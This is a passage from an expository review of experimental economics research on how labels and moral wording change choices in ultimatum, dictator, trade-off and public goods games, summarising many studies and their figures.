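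Caution doesn't explain this result. Suppose a responder is sure that she would refuse 2 and accept 4, but can't decide about 3. If she marks only the offers she is sure about, her minimum will be 4 when she marks offers to accept and 3 when she marks offers to reject. Fabre and colleagues found the opposite, with higher minimums when responders marked offers to reject, so responders seem to have marked some of the doubtful offers too. The verb in the question apparently made them more likely to do what it named, as Fabre and colleagues had expected.

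In the second experiment by Fabre and colleagues, 400 proposers chose either how much to keep or how much to give. Surprisingly, those who chose how much to keep were more generous. Fabre and colleagues suggest that thinking about keeping money made proposers notice what the responder would lose, and that they offered more to avoid feeling guilty. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and planned to repeat the experiment to check it. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether a selfish-sounding verb makes proposers more generous.

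### Offers and thresholds

The evidence that labels affect responders is better than the evidence that they affect proposers. Eriksson and colleagues found fewer refusals with "reduce" in all three experiments that measured them, and Larrick and Blount's second players also refused less when refusing looked worse. Each of Eriksson and colleagues' responders faced a single offer of a quarter, so the results show that the share of people whose minimum was above a quarter fell by 12 to 21 percentage points, but not what happened to the average minimum. Only the accept-or-reject experiment by Fabre and colleagues measured the minimum itself, and there the change came from the form of the question, which contained no moral language.

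Describing the game as a sale lowered proposers' offers, describing it as a common pool led them to claim less, and asking what they would "keep" raised their offers, contrary to expectation. None of these wordings told proposers that a low offer was wrong, and the first two changed much of the description at once. Weak labels may also have very little effect. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* (2017) reports that many experiments described the setting in a single sentence and got results close to those of the unlabelled game. The dictator and trade-off games provide a clearer test of moral wording, because experimenters have given players' choices openly moral names.

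A label on the responder's act could still change offers indirectly, by changing which offer is most profitable. Suppose proposers in Eriksson and colleagues' first experiment had been free to choose their offers. Offering $25 would have earned them about $44 on average in the "reject" group, where 59% of responders would have let them keep the other $75, and about $60 in the "reduce" group, where 80% would have. An equal split would have earned them $50, assuming everyone accepted it. The ranking is the same in the paid experiment, where the low offer would have earned about 91 cents under "reject" and $1.15 under "reduce", compared with $1 from an equal split.

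A selfish proposer who understood this would split the money equally when responders could "reject" his offer, but would keep three quarters when they could instead "reduce" his payoff. It is unclear whether real proposers would do so. Eriksson and colleagues' proposers had no choice about what to offer, and the bargainers in *Framing the Game* were bad at predicting how a description would affect the other player.

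## Moral wording when the other side cannot refuse

A selfish proposer already has a reason to offer close to half, because the offer can be refused. A selfish dictator has no such reason, so moral wording has more room to change what a dictator gives. In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) asked 369 people what would be morally right in the dictator game, and 89% chose giving half. Dictators in experiments give only about half that much on average.

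### Asking what is right before the choice

Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, gave online workers in the United States 20 cents each and let them pass on any part of it to someone who had nothing. One group decided how much to give without a prompt. Just before deciding, a second group had to state what they "personally think is the morally right thing to do", and a third what their society considers morally right. The second group was therefore stating a personal norm and the third an injunctive norm, and neither question included an instruction to act on the answer.

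The two questions had similar effects, so Capraro and colleagues combined them. They then used the same questions in four further experiments.

| Decision | No question | After a moral question | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, share given (282 people) | 21.2% | 30.6% | 0.005 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share given (257) | 32.9% | 48.0% | 0.023 |
| Second dictator game, itself without a question (172) | 18.0% | 25.5% | 0.019 |
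| Second game of the other kind, itself without a question (537) | 30.9% | 36.8% | 0.034 (pooled) |
| Gift to Emergency, out of 50 cents | 5.9 cents | 8.3 cents | 0.029 |
| Gift to Give for France, out of 50 cents | 8.9 cents | 13.0 cents | 0.001 |

The first experiment found a rise of 9 percentage points, but judging by its p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 points. Even after the question, the average gift was well below half, the share most people call right.

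In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each get 10 cents and choose at the same time whether to keep it or give it to the other. The experimenter doubles whatever a player gives, so both get 20 cents if both give and 10 if both keep. Each player still earns more by keeping, whatever the other does. The moral question raised giving by 15 points, but this result is harder to interpret than the dictator result because players knew their partner had read the same instructions. Someone who had just answered a question about morality could expect the partner to be more generous too.

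The next two experiments tested whether the moral question's effect carries over to a later decision. Some earlier research had found that people who have just done something good allow themselves to behave worse afterwards. Capraro and colleagues had people play a second dictator game, over 40 cents instead of 20 so that they wouldn't just repeat their first answer. Those who had answered the moral question before the first game gave more in the second.

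It is much less certain that the effect carries over to a different game. Some people answered a question before a dictator game and then played a prisoner's dilemma without one, while others played the games in the opposite order. None of the four comparisons was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.89. Pooling them, Capraro and colleagues estimated that about 63% of the original effect carried over, with an interval from 5% to 122%. The question therefore probably didn't backfire, but the interval is too wide to show how much of its effect lasts. The two games were also only minutes apart. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by Dal Bó and Dal Bó in which a reminder of the Golden Rule raised cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma for only a few rounds.

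In the charity experiment, 1,662 workers finished a five-minute survey for 50 cents and could then give some of that fee to a charity. Half were asked about Emergency, which treats victims of war, and the others about Give for France, which was raising money for victims of the attack in Nice on 14 July 2016, one to three days before the experiment. The moral questions were about situations other than the donation. Some people were asked whether it is right to help a stranger in need, and others read the rules of a dictator game and said what would be right there. Gifts rose by about 44% overall, but this was only 2 to 4 cents per person.

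### Six names for the same two acts

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) had each of 567 dictators either take 50 cents or let another participant have all of it. Because the choice was all-or-nothing, they could write six versions of the instructions that differed in only one word.

| Selfish act | Generous act | Chose the generous act |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | Don't steal | 30% |
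| Take | Don't take | 15% |
| Demand | Don't demand | 15% |
| Don't donate | Donate | 12% |
| Don't give | Give | 9% |
| Don't boost | Boost | 5% |

Capraro and Vanzo published the highest and lowest rates, and the other four can be calculated from their statistical estimates. "Steal" produced significantly more generosity than every other word. Differences among the remaining five words were modest. "Boost" produced significantly less generosity than "take" and "demand", but no other pair, including "donate" and "give", differed reliably.

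Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 new people to rate all twelve acts from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". For each word, they subtracted the rating of the selfish act from that of the generous one. The larger this difference, the more dictators had chosen the generous act. The raters hadn't played as dictators, so they had no choices of their own to justify. But the comparison rests on only six words. Each rater also saw all six versions, which probably made the contrast between "steal" and "take" sharper than it was for the dictators, who each saw only one.

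On these figures, a recipient could expect about 15 cents if the dictator's options were worded with "steal" and 2.5 cents if they were worded with "boost". In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2022) let 332 recipients choose which of the six versions a dictator would see, without the dictators' knowledge. Recipients chose "steal" significantly more often than chance (one in six).

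Some recipients might have chosen "steal" because they liked the word, so the researchers ran another experiment in which recipients and dictators each chose between "steal" and "boost". Half of the recipients chose "steal", compared with 30.5% of the dictators, which suggests that about a fifth of recipients chose it to earn more. In a separate group, 50% of the recipients who chose "steal" expected the dictator to be generous, compared with 25% of those who chose "boost". Both groups greatly overestimated the dictators' generosity, but they were almost exactly right about how much it differed between the words. These recipients were better at picking a profitable description than the bargainers in *Framing the Game*, although most didn't exploit the wording. A dictator who knew that the recipient had picked "steal" might well resent it and keep the money.

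Loaded words can also make a bad act look good. Scigała and colleagues found that people who scored high on honesty and humility could be led to accept a bribe when it was called a "cooperation act" (described in Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024, *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*).

### Labels that did nothing

Other experiments have found that social labels do not affect dictators' behaviour. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) reported three large ones in *Do people care about social context?*, and Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game*.

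Liberman and colleagues found that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". Such a name can change what players expect of each other. When Ellingsen and colleagues had the players move one after the other, so that the second player knew what the first had done, the name no longer had an effect. A dictator has nobody's behaviour to predict, so a label can change his choice only by changing what he wants or how he sees the act. If labels don't change dictators' choices, that suggests they work mostly through expectations.

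The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Like several other teams, Capraro and Vanzo found no significant difference between "give" and "take". Their strongest evidence comes from a word that accuses the dictator of a crime. Plausibly, a mild label has little effect on a dictator's choice, while an openly moral one can have a considerable effect.

"Steal" may also suggest that the money already belongs to the recipient, and dictators respond to that. In a classroom experiment, *Mine, Ours or Yours?* (Bergh and Wichardt, 2018) compared three sets of standard instructions, none of them meant to be loaded. Students gave away 52% of the money when the instructions presented the task as dividing something, and 35% when they presented it as being generous. This 17-point gap is larger than the effect of the moral question. *Charitable Giving* (Keser and Späth, 2021) found that people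 left significantly more to a charity when the instructions described the charity as the owner of the money.

In a 2024 review, Capraro and colleagues tried to measure the effect of wording using 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 papers. They had the language model GPT-4 estimate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how positive or negative people would find each act as described. Within each paper, they compared these scores with how often people shared. People shared more when the wording presented sharing more favourably relative to keeping, with a pooled slope of 0.08 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.13. This suggests that wording matters beyond a single striking word. However, GPT-4 may have seen some of these experiments in training, in which case its scores could partly reflect the results they were supposed to predict.

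### The trade-off game

A dictator who gives half may want to do right or may just dislike inequality. Capraro and Rand used the trade-off game to tell these motives apart. In it, one person chooses between two ways of paying himself and two others, who have no say.

| Payoffs in cents | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13 | 13 | 13 | 39 |
| Larger split | 15 | 23 | 13 | 51 |
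| Larger split, as later repaired | 13 | 23 | 13 | 49 |

One choice is more equal and the other is more generous, so it isn't obvious which is right. In one version of the instructions, choosing the larger split was "to be nice" and choosing the equal one was "not to be nice". In the other version, the names were swapped. When Capraro and Rand asked people which option was morally right, 77% named the equal split if it was called nice, but 14% did if the larger split was called nice.

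The choices moved in the same direction.

| Experiment | Chose the equal split when it had the good name | Chose the equal split when the larger one had the good name |
|---|---|---|
| "Nice", 498 people | 47% | 6% |
| "Nice", 379 people | 49% | 9% |
| "More fair" or "more generous", 263 people | 55% | 23% |
| Repaired game, 784 people | 60% | 31% |

These effects are very large for a change of label, but the labels changed what people called right more than how people acted. In the first two experiments, about half of the players still chose the larger split when it was labelled "not nice".

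Capraro and Rand also had the same people play a prisoner's dilemma or a dictator game. Those who chose the "nice" option in the trade-off game had been more generous as dictators, whichever split had that name. When the equal split was "nice", those who chose it had given 40% of their money as dictators, and those who didn't had given 19%. When the larger split was "nice", the figures were 30% and 17%. If generous dictators disliked inequality, they should have preferred the equal split under either name, and if they cared about the total, they should have preferred the larger one. Capraro and Rand concluded that a general preference for doing the right thing drives giving in these games.

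Capraro and Rand checked two other explanations. Players might take the nice name as a hint about what most people choose, so in one experiment they showed players that four out of five earlier players had chosen a particular option. This had little effect on players' choices and no detectable effect on the link between making the nice choice and giving. The link might also only show that some people prefer doing something to doing nothing, because the nice choice and giving in the dictator game had both always been the active options. In the last experiment, dictators could take money from the other person, so the generous choice was to do nothing, and the link remained.

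Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, found more problems with the design. The larger split paid the chooser 2 cents extra, so a selfish person would choose it and also give little as a dictator. That alone could make people who chose the equal split look generous. The nice option still required the player to change a starting position, while the other left things as they were, and people often judge acting and not acting differently. Because one option had a good name and the other a bad one, it was impossible to tell whether players were attracted by the first or avoiding the second.

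Their repaired game paid the chooser 13 cents either way and gave no starting position. It labeled only one option, for example "be fair" or "be unfair", and called the other "Option 2". The label still shifted choices by about 29 percentage points. Giving one option a bad name had as large an effect as giving the other a good name.

The link with giving survived too, but it was weaker.

| Average share given as dictator | Equal split had the good name: chose it | chose the larger split | Larger split had the good name: chose it | chose the equal split |
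|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, "fair" and "generous" | 37% | 19% | 30% | 14% |
| Repaired game | 34% | 24% | 32% | 25% |

The differences between the two kinds of people shrank from 18 and 16 points to 10 and 7. Removing the 2 cents that gave selfish players a reason to choose the larger split probably explains some of this. It can't explain all of it, because the difference also shrank when the larger split had the good name, where Tappin and Capraro expected the 2 cents to have hidden part of the link. Naming only one option may also have been a weaker hint. The repaired experiment is still good evidence that people who give more respond more to moral names, but the tendency is modest. Many people who ignored the name also gave money, and many who followed it gave little.

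Following the name in the repaired game costs the chooser nothing. The original game, despite its faults, is more informative here because players who chose the equal split gave up 2 cents and also left another person 10 cents poorer. A responder who refuses a low offer similarly pays to make the outcome equal, and someone else loses more than she does. Nearly half of the players chose the equal split when it was called "nice", while only about a fifth of the responders in Eriksson and colleagues' experiments refused when refusing was called "reducing" the other's payoff. The games differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, since a responder is reacting to a proposer who seems to have treated her badly. But the trade-off game makes it more plausible that the name of a refusal matters. Capraro also used the trade-off game separately, to sort ultimatum players by motive.

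### When people disagree about what is right

Moral wording raises giving on average, but it can affect people's choices in different ways. In *"Do the right thing" for whom?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020) asked 502 people five questions and put those who gave the same answer to at least three in the same group. Each person then divided 100 points between themselves and a member of their own group, another 100 between themselves and a member of the other group, and a third 100 between one member of each group. They then made all three decisions again with the instruction "do what you think is morally right", which is almost the same instruction that Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara gave their ultimatum players.

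Gifts to people's own group rose from 39.8 to 44.8 points, and gifts to the other group from 32.9 to 41.0. Favouritism fell by almost half, from 7 points to 4. However, about 72% of people favoured their own group exactly as much as before, about 20% favoured it less and 7% favoured it more. Those 7% may have been following their conscience too, since many people regard loyalty to one's own group as a duty. Their change doesn't seem to be random noise, because people whose favouritism grew when it cost them money were also more likely to show an increase when it didn't.

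Everyone in this experiment made the decision first without the instruction and then with it. They could take "do what you think is morally right" as a hint that their first answer wasn't good enough, while a wish to seem consistent would lead them to repeat it. Bilancini and colleagues mention both possibilities. A separate group that decided only with the instruction would have avoided the problem.

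Kurschilgen (2021), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, chose a situation in which people clearly disagree. Dictators made 36 choices about whether to pay 10 tokens to raise or lower the other person's income. For example, a dictator with 110 tokens could pay 10 to raise a recipient's income from 120 to 204. Someone who cares about total income would pay, but someone who cares about equality wouldn't. In another choice, a dictator with 90 tokens could pay 10 to cut a recipient's income from 180 to 96, and someone who cares about equality would pay.

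Participants who said what they thought was morally right, before they knew whether they would be dictators or recipients, were then willing to sacrifice 92% more money than those who hadn't been asked. Their choices were also 33% more spread out between the two ideals, with men moving towards the larger total and women towards equality. Telling dictators what most others had chosen did not bring their choices back together.

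Nearly everyone agrees on how to divide a plain 10 euros, so moral wording should draw offers together, and in the online ultimatum experiment the spread of offers did shrink. Kurschilgen's result suggests that moral wording could push offers apart in a dispute like the one between the Vienna quiz winners and losers, where people could reasonably defend either equal or proportional shares. If each bargainer became more attached to a different principle, agreement might become harder. This is a guess based on the experiments above, because Kurschilgen's recipients couldn't argue back.

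### How much room the wording has

Comparing the dictator experiments with the ultimatum experiment, the moral wording had the largest effect on the people who started furthest from half.

| Game and moral wording | Average given without it | Average given with it | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, question first | 21.2% | 30.6% | 9.4 |
| Dictator game with the other group, instruction | 32.9% | 41.0% | 8.1 |
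| Dictator game with the own group, instruction | 39.8% | 44.8% | 5.0 |
| Ultimatum game, instruction | 47.9% | 49.5% | 1.6 |

Offers rose by 6 points in the impunity game, where proposers also could not lose money by offering too little. These experiments used different sums, wordings and participants, so the ranking of the effects matters more than their exact sizes.

The table doesn't show that moral wording is more persuasive in the dictator game. The question closed about a third of the distance to an equal split among the dictators who started at 21%. The instruction closed about three quarters of the much smaller distance in the ultimatum game, although that figure is very uncertain. Dictators start further from an equal split, and each step toward it costs them more. A dictator who moves from nothing to half gives up half of his money, while a proposer who moves from 4 to 5 gives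 up one euro that he might have lost anyway if his offer were refused.

For proposers, the best predictor of the wording's effect may be how far their usual offers fall below what they think is right. In Utrecht, where offers started well below half, thinking of the other person raised offers by about as much as the moral question raised giving among dictators. The dictator experiments are little help in predicting how responders will behave, because a recipient who can't refuse never has to name the smallest amount she would accept.

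## What the wording changes: motives, beliefs or the meaning of the act

Moral wording could change how much weight people give to doing right, what they believe about other people, or what they take the act to be. A dictator who gives more after being asked a moral question may now care more about doing what he already thought was right. A player in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate because the wording led her to expect her partner to cooperate. A responder who would "reject" an offer but won't "reduce" the proposer's payoff may see these as two different acts. The three explanations predict different things about which wordings will work and on whom.

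### Money plus a weight on what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, wrote down a simple formula that separates the weight from the meaning. A person's satisfaction with an act *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(money from *a*) + γ · *N*(*a*)

*V* is the value she puts on the money. *N* is how appropriate people collectively think the act is, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. γ is how much she cares about appropriateness. Someone with a γ of 0 always takes the most money. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this one can give different values to two acts that leave everyone with the same money, because *N* is a rating of the act, not of the payoffs.

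In an invented example, a responder who values each euro at 1 is offered 2 euros out of 10. People rate accepting at 0, so accepting is worth 2 to her. They rate "rejecting" the offer at 0.4 but "reducing" the proposer's payoff at −0.2. Refusing brings no money, so its value is γ times its rating.

| Weight γ | Value of refusing when the act is "reject" | Value of refusing when the act is "reduce" |
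|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −1.2 |

Changing the label changes the rating, which moves her to the other column. With a weight of 6, she refuses under "reject" and accepts under "reduce". A moral instruction that makes her care more about doing right increases the weight, which moves her down a row. This turns an acceptance into a refusal under "reject", but makes her even less willing to refuse under "reduce".

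So a moral instruction should increase refusals only if people think refusing is better than accepting, and its effect should be smaller the closer the two ratings are. This may partly explain why the instruction in the online ultimatum game did not change minimum acceptable offers. When Eriksson and colleagues asked whether "rejecting" a quarter of the pie was the right thing to do, the median answer was the midpoint of the scale. An experiment that combined the instruction with both labels for refusing could test this, since the instruction should increase refusals under one label and reduce them under the other.

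### Rating an act before anyone chooses it

The formula is only useful if researchers can measure *N* separately from behaviour. Otherwise they could explain any choice by saying that people must have thought it appropriate. Krupka and Weber had 199 people read about a dictator game and rate the appropriateness of every possible act on a four-point scale. One of these ratings, picked at random, earned the rater $5 or $10 if it matched the most common rating in the session. This gave raters a reason to report what they thought others would say, so *N* is an injunctive norm rather than a personal one.

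In one version of the game, the dictator started with $10 and could give some of it away. In the other, both players started with $5, and the dictator could give money or take it. The possible final amounts were the same in both versions.

| Final amounts for dictator and recipient | Average rating when the dictator starts with $10 | Average rating when each starts with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
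| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking money to be worse than failing to give it, especially when the dictator left the recipient with something. From these ratings, Krupka and Weber predicted that more dictators would split the money equally in the second version, and that those who didn't would more often take everything. They then ran both versions with 106 new dictators. Excluding the few who left the recipient more than half, 17% of dictators split the money equally in the first version and 37% in the second. Of those who left the recipient less than half, 40% kept everything in the first version and 52% in the second.

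By their estimate, one point on the rating scale was worth about $2.83 to a dictator. In the first version, keeping all $10 was then worth 10 − 2.83 × 0.80, or about $7.7, against $7.5 for an equal split. In the second version, the equal split was worth slightly more, at $7.6 against $7.5. Real dictators differ a lot, so these figures describe an average taste and not any one person's choice. But they show how a modest change in the ratings can change a decision. A modest change in the dollar value of a point could also do so, since at $3 a point the equal split would have been worth more in the first version too.

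Krupka and Weber found no significant difference between the two versions in the weight people put on propriety. When they collected ratings for dictator games from earlier experiments, they again found that people would give up about $5 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, although the estimate from one of those experiments was only $2.67. These results are the best evidence that a description can change behaviour by changing what an act means, without changing how much people care about propriety. But they are limited as evidence about wording, because the second version also changed who held the money at the start.

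The raters never played the game, but dictators do not seem to rate their own options much more kindly. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected such ratings from dictators, recipients and uninvolved people and found that the role made little difference. Rustichini and Villeval's dictators, by contrast, lowered their standard of fairness after they had played. But those dictators were reporting their own opinion, while people in Krupka and Weber's procedure earn money by guessing the common opinion.

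Players can supply their own meaning when the experimenter doesn't. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that, in a public goods game, the real-life situations players thought of influenced them much as a label did. If so, behavior in a neutral baseline is an average over the meanings players brought with them.

Krupka and Weber's dictators read nothing about morality, so the stable weight they put on social appropriateness doesn't show that a moral instruction would leave that weight unchanged. The best evidence on moral instructions is that other dictators gave more after they were asked what was morally right, and still gave more in a second game without the question. The simplest explanation is that the question increased the weight, since dictators don't have to predict anyone's move and most people already call half the right gift. But the question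 might instead have made small gifts look worse, which would be a change in the ratings. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by collecting ratings of every possible gift with and without the question.

### What players expect of each other

As Mollerstrom and her co-authors recount, in 1958 Morton Deutsch told some players of a prisoner's dilemma to think of themselves as partners who cared about each other's welfare, and told others that their only motivation should be to win as much money as possible for themselves. These heavily loaded instructions changed how people played. But a player told that she and the other player are partners will probably expect him to cooperate, so the change might have come from her expectations, her motives or both.

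Mollerstrom, Tore Ellingsen and two colleagues took up that problem in 2012, in the experiment mentioned earlier that gave a prisoner's dilemma two different names. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when the second player could see the first one's move, and also when only one of the two controlled her own decision. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those cases too.

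Goerg and colleagues summarise the resulting theory by saying that a game's name is a coordination device. Suppose two people would each like to cooperate if the other does, but would hate to be the only one. Mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are then both stable, since neither player wants to depart from either one alone. Unless they can already see the other's choice, each player needs a clue about which outcome the other has in mind, and the name of the game provides one.

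Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, measured players' expectations directly. They put 255 people in Bonn, nearly all students, into groups of three and gave each person 20 tokens. Tokens in a common project grew by half and the three players shared the result equally, so a player got back only half a token for each one she contributed. Some groups read about "the experiment" and others about "the community experiment". Half of the groups under each name chose how much to put in, and the other half chose how much to take out. After choosing, the players guessed what the other two had contributed and what the other two had guessed, and an exactly correct guess paid €20.

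| Average out of 20 tokens | Neutral name | "Community" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.061 |
| What players thought the others contributed | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.074 |
| What players thought the others expected | 7.3 | 5.8 | 0.054 |

In Bonn, the word "community" lowered both expectations and contributions, the opposite of what most people would guess. Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for community, acquired authoritarian overtones in the twentieth century. Students might also associate it with dirty shared kitchens in dormitories. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 48 students in St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong corporate identity. These students behaved much like those in Bonn under the neutral name, but "community" raised both their expectations of each other and their contributions.

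Players who expected others to contribute more also contributed more themselves, which fits the belief account. However, they made their guesses after choosing, and people tend to assume that others are like themselves, so their contributions may have partly shaped their guesses. The St. Gallen result also does not favour beliefs over meaning. If the word reminds one group of clubs and another of dirty kitchens, it has changed both what they expect and what they think they are taking part in.

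Later results are mixed. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' expectations. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, measured people's general concern for others as well as their beliefs. Both predicted contributions, but the labels had no consistent effect. The belief account explains well why names sometimes raise cooperation and sometimes lower it, and it is probably right for most names given to a whole game.

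### The responder moves last

Once a responder has seen the offer, say 2 euros out of 10, her beliefs about what the proposer will do next cannot affect her answer, because he has no further move. The second player in the prisoner's dilemma is in the same position, and the word "community" had no effect on that player.

Yet wording does affect responders in this position. The word "reduce" made refusals rarer among Eriksson and colleagues' responders, as did two of the phrases used in Utrecht. Both groups knew the offer before they answered, so expectations about the other player's behaviour can't have produced either result.

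The responder probably differs from the second player in the prisoner's dilemma because the words describe different things. "Community Game" describes the whole situation and hints at how people in it behave, while "reduce" describes the responder's own act and draws attention to what it does to somebody else. Once the responder has seen the offer, the hint is no longer useful, but the act still affects the other person in the same way. The dictator experiments fit this explanation, since Dreber and colleagues found that social labels had no effect, while Capraro and Vanzo found that "steal" had a considerable effect.

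Other kinds of belief can still matter to a responder. Dufwenberg and colleagues base part of their theory on guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. In their example, one dictator divides $1,000 in the "let's-split-a-grand game" and another divides the same sum in the "German tipping game". The first may give half and the second small change, because each thinks the recipient expects it. Neither dictator has to predict anybody's behaviour. Similarly, a responder might accept 2 euros because the wording suggests that the proposer expected her to, or refuse them because the proposer had read a request to be moral and offered 2 anyway. In the second case, the instruction would have made the offer look worse without changing how much she cares about morality.

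Expectations about offers also matter when responders state a minimum in advance, as all responders did in the online experiment with the moral instruction. A responder who thinks nearly everyone will offer 5 expects to lose almost nothing by insisting on 5, and the instruction may have led responders to think this. That could have helped to raise minimums in the impunity game. But proposers also made more equal offers after the instruction in the ultimatum game, where minimums didn't rise, so this can't be the whole explanation.

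A proposer who reads a moral instruction might offer 5 because he now expects responders to insist on it. That expectation can't explain the rise in offers in the impunity game, where he keeps his share even if the responder refuses.

### Sorting players by the names they follow

In his main experiment of 2018, Capraro tried to identify people who care about doing right among ordinary ultimatum players, without using moral wording in the bargaining itself. Between their decisions as proposer and responder, his 575 players played the trade-off game, in which the experimenter uses the word "nice" for either the equal split or the unequal one with the larger total.

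Capraro assumed that everybody has one of three motives and keeps it in both games. Whatever the splits are called, inequity-averse people choose the equal one and self-interested people choose the larger one, because it pays them 2 cents more. Moral people choose whichever split is called "nice". A single choice doesn't show which type a person is, but moral people choose the same split as inequity-averse people under one set of names and the same split as self-interested people under the other.

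| Split called "nice" | Split chosen | Types who choose it, in the model | Average offer | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Inequity-averse and moral | 46% | 41% |
| Equal | Larger | Self-interested | 48% | 35% |
| Larger | Equal | Inequity-averse | 50% | 38% |
| Larger | Larger | Self-interested and moral | 44% | 34% |

Suppose moral people offer more than self-interested people because they think half is right. Capraro also assumes that inequity-averse people offer more than self-interested people, as earlier research suggests. When the equal split is called "nice", both moral and inequity-averse people choose it, and only self-interested people choose the larger split. Those who choose the equal split should therefore make higher offers on average, whatever the proportions of moral and inequity-averse people among them.

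The equal-splitters offered 46% and the others 48%, which is not a reliable difference (p = 0.994). When the larger split was called "nice", those who chose the equal split did offer more, by 50% to 44% (p = 0.001). Both results are possible only if moral people make the lowest offers of the three types, with the self-interested above them. Capraro concluded that high offers come from inequity aversion and, to a lesser extent, self-interest, and that morality plays no part in them.

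In the two rows that contain a single type, the average offer is 48% for self-interested people and 50% for inequity-averse people. Taken literally, the model then implies that moral people offered less than 44%, since otherwise the average in the last row would be higher. It is hard to see why people with a strong wish to do right would offer less than selfish people when nearly everyone says that half is right. More likely, the model has misclassified some people.

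The most important assumption is that people who follow the word "nice" are moral. The ultimatum game in this experiment had no "nice" option, so people who rely on a name to tell them what is right had nothing to follow. Capraro concedes that some players may follow the name because they guess what the experimenter wants, and he counts that as a form of sensitivity to norms. But people who are sensitive to an experimenter's words may not be the ones who act on their own convictions when there are no such words. The test also classifies someone as inequity-averse if she is convinced that equality is right and is willing to go against the label.

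The other assumptions also matter, because people may have more than one motive and may weigh their motives differently when a stranger can refuse their offer. The design can't distinguish spite from inequity aversion, or a wish to increase the total from self-interest. The group that chose the equal split despite its name may also have been very small. In Capraro and Rand's experiments with the same names, fewer than a tenth of players did so, which here would mean fewer than 30 people.

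The results for responders are less clear. People who chose the equal split set higher minimums under either name (41% against 35%, and 38% against 34%), which is consistent with three orderings of the types. Capraro chose the ordering in which moral people demand about as much as self-interested people, because those who chose the larger split demanded nearly the same whether or not moral people were among them (34% with them and 35% without). But among those who chose the equal split, inequity-averse people alone demanded 38%, and adding moral people raised the average to 41%, so moral people must have demanded more than 41%. This contradicts the comparison among those who chose the larger split, which implies that moral people demanded less than 34%. The gaps are small and could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether morality affects minimums.

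### Moral scores and minimums

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara returned to the question in the first study of their 2025 paper, using a measure that doesn't depend on labels. Of the 1,542 participants, 819 played the ultimatum game and 723 the impunity game. They filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire at the end, so that it couldn't influence their bargaining. It asks people to rate, from 0 to 5, how much various considerations matter to their moral judgements, such as whether someone cared for a vulnerable person or betrayed a group, and how far they agree with certain moral statements.

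| Change in cents for each extra point on the questionnaire | Ultimatum game | Impunity game |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0.019 (p = 0.730) | 0.449 (p < 0.001) |
| Minimum acceptable offer | 0.200 (p = 0.018) | 0.236 (p = 0.036) |

The offers support Capraro's 2018 conclusion about ultimatum proposers, but they also show that it doesn't generalise to people who make offers without fear of refusal. In Krupka and Weber's formula, the weight on social appropriateness matters only if the appropriate offer costs the proposer money. It does for an impunity proposer, but not for an ultimatum proposer who expects people to refuse anything less than half.

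The minimums contradict the earlier conclusion about responders. People with higher moral scores demanded more in the ultimatum game, and the difference was about as large as in the impunity game. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara also included the repaired trade-off game, which gave the same pattern. People who chose the option with the good name set higher minimums in both games but made higher offers only in the impunity game. So with a larger sample and a better design, researchers found a moral motive among ultimatum responders using the same sorting method that had earlier shown none. Capraro also cites an experiment by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov in which people who followed rules in an unrelated task refused more low offers but didn't make higher ones.

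The relationship is weak, though. Someone who scores two points higher on the questionnaire, a big difference on a six-point scale, would demand only 0.4 cents more out of 10. This may be why the moral instruction in the second study had no visible effect on ultimatum minimums. If that one-sentence instruction made people as moral as those who score one point higher, minimums would rise by about 0.2 cents, which is just inside the interval for the instruction's effect.

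The questionnaire results also show that a stronger concern for morality needn't move everyone's minimum in the same direction. In the impunity game, people who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity set higher minimums, but people who cared more about harm and fairness set lower ones. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggest that the second group saw no point in a refusal that does nothing to the proposer. In the ultimatum game, only concern for loyalty, authority and purity predicted minimums. The researchers ran these comparisons after the planned analysis, and a correlation can't show that moral concern caused the demands. But if the pattern is real, making everyone care more about morality could leave the average minimum unchanged, because people disagree about whether refusing is appropriate.

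### Money taken from a charity

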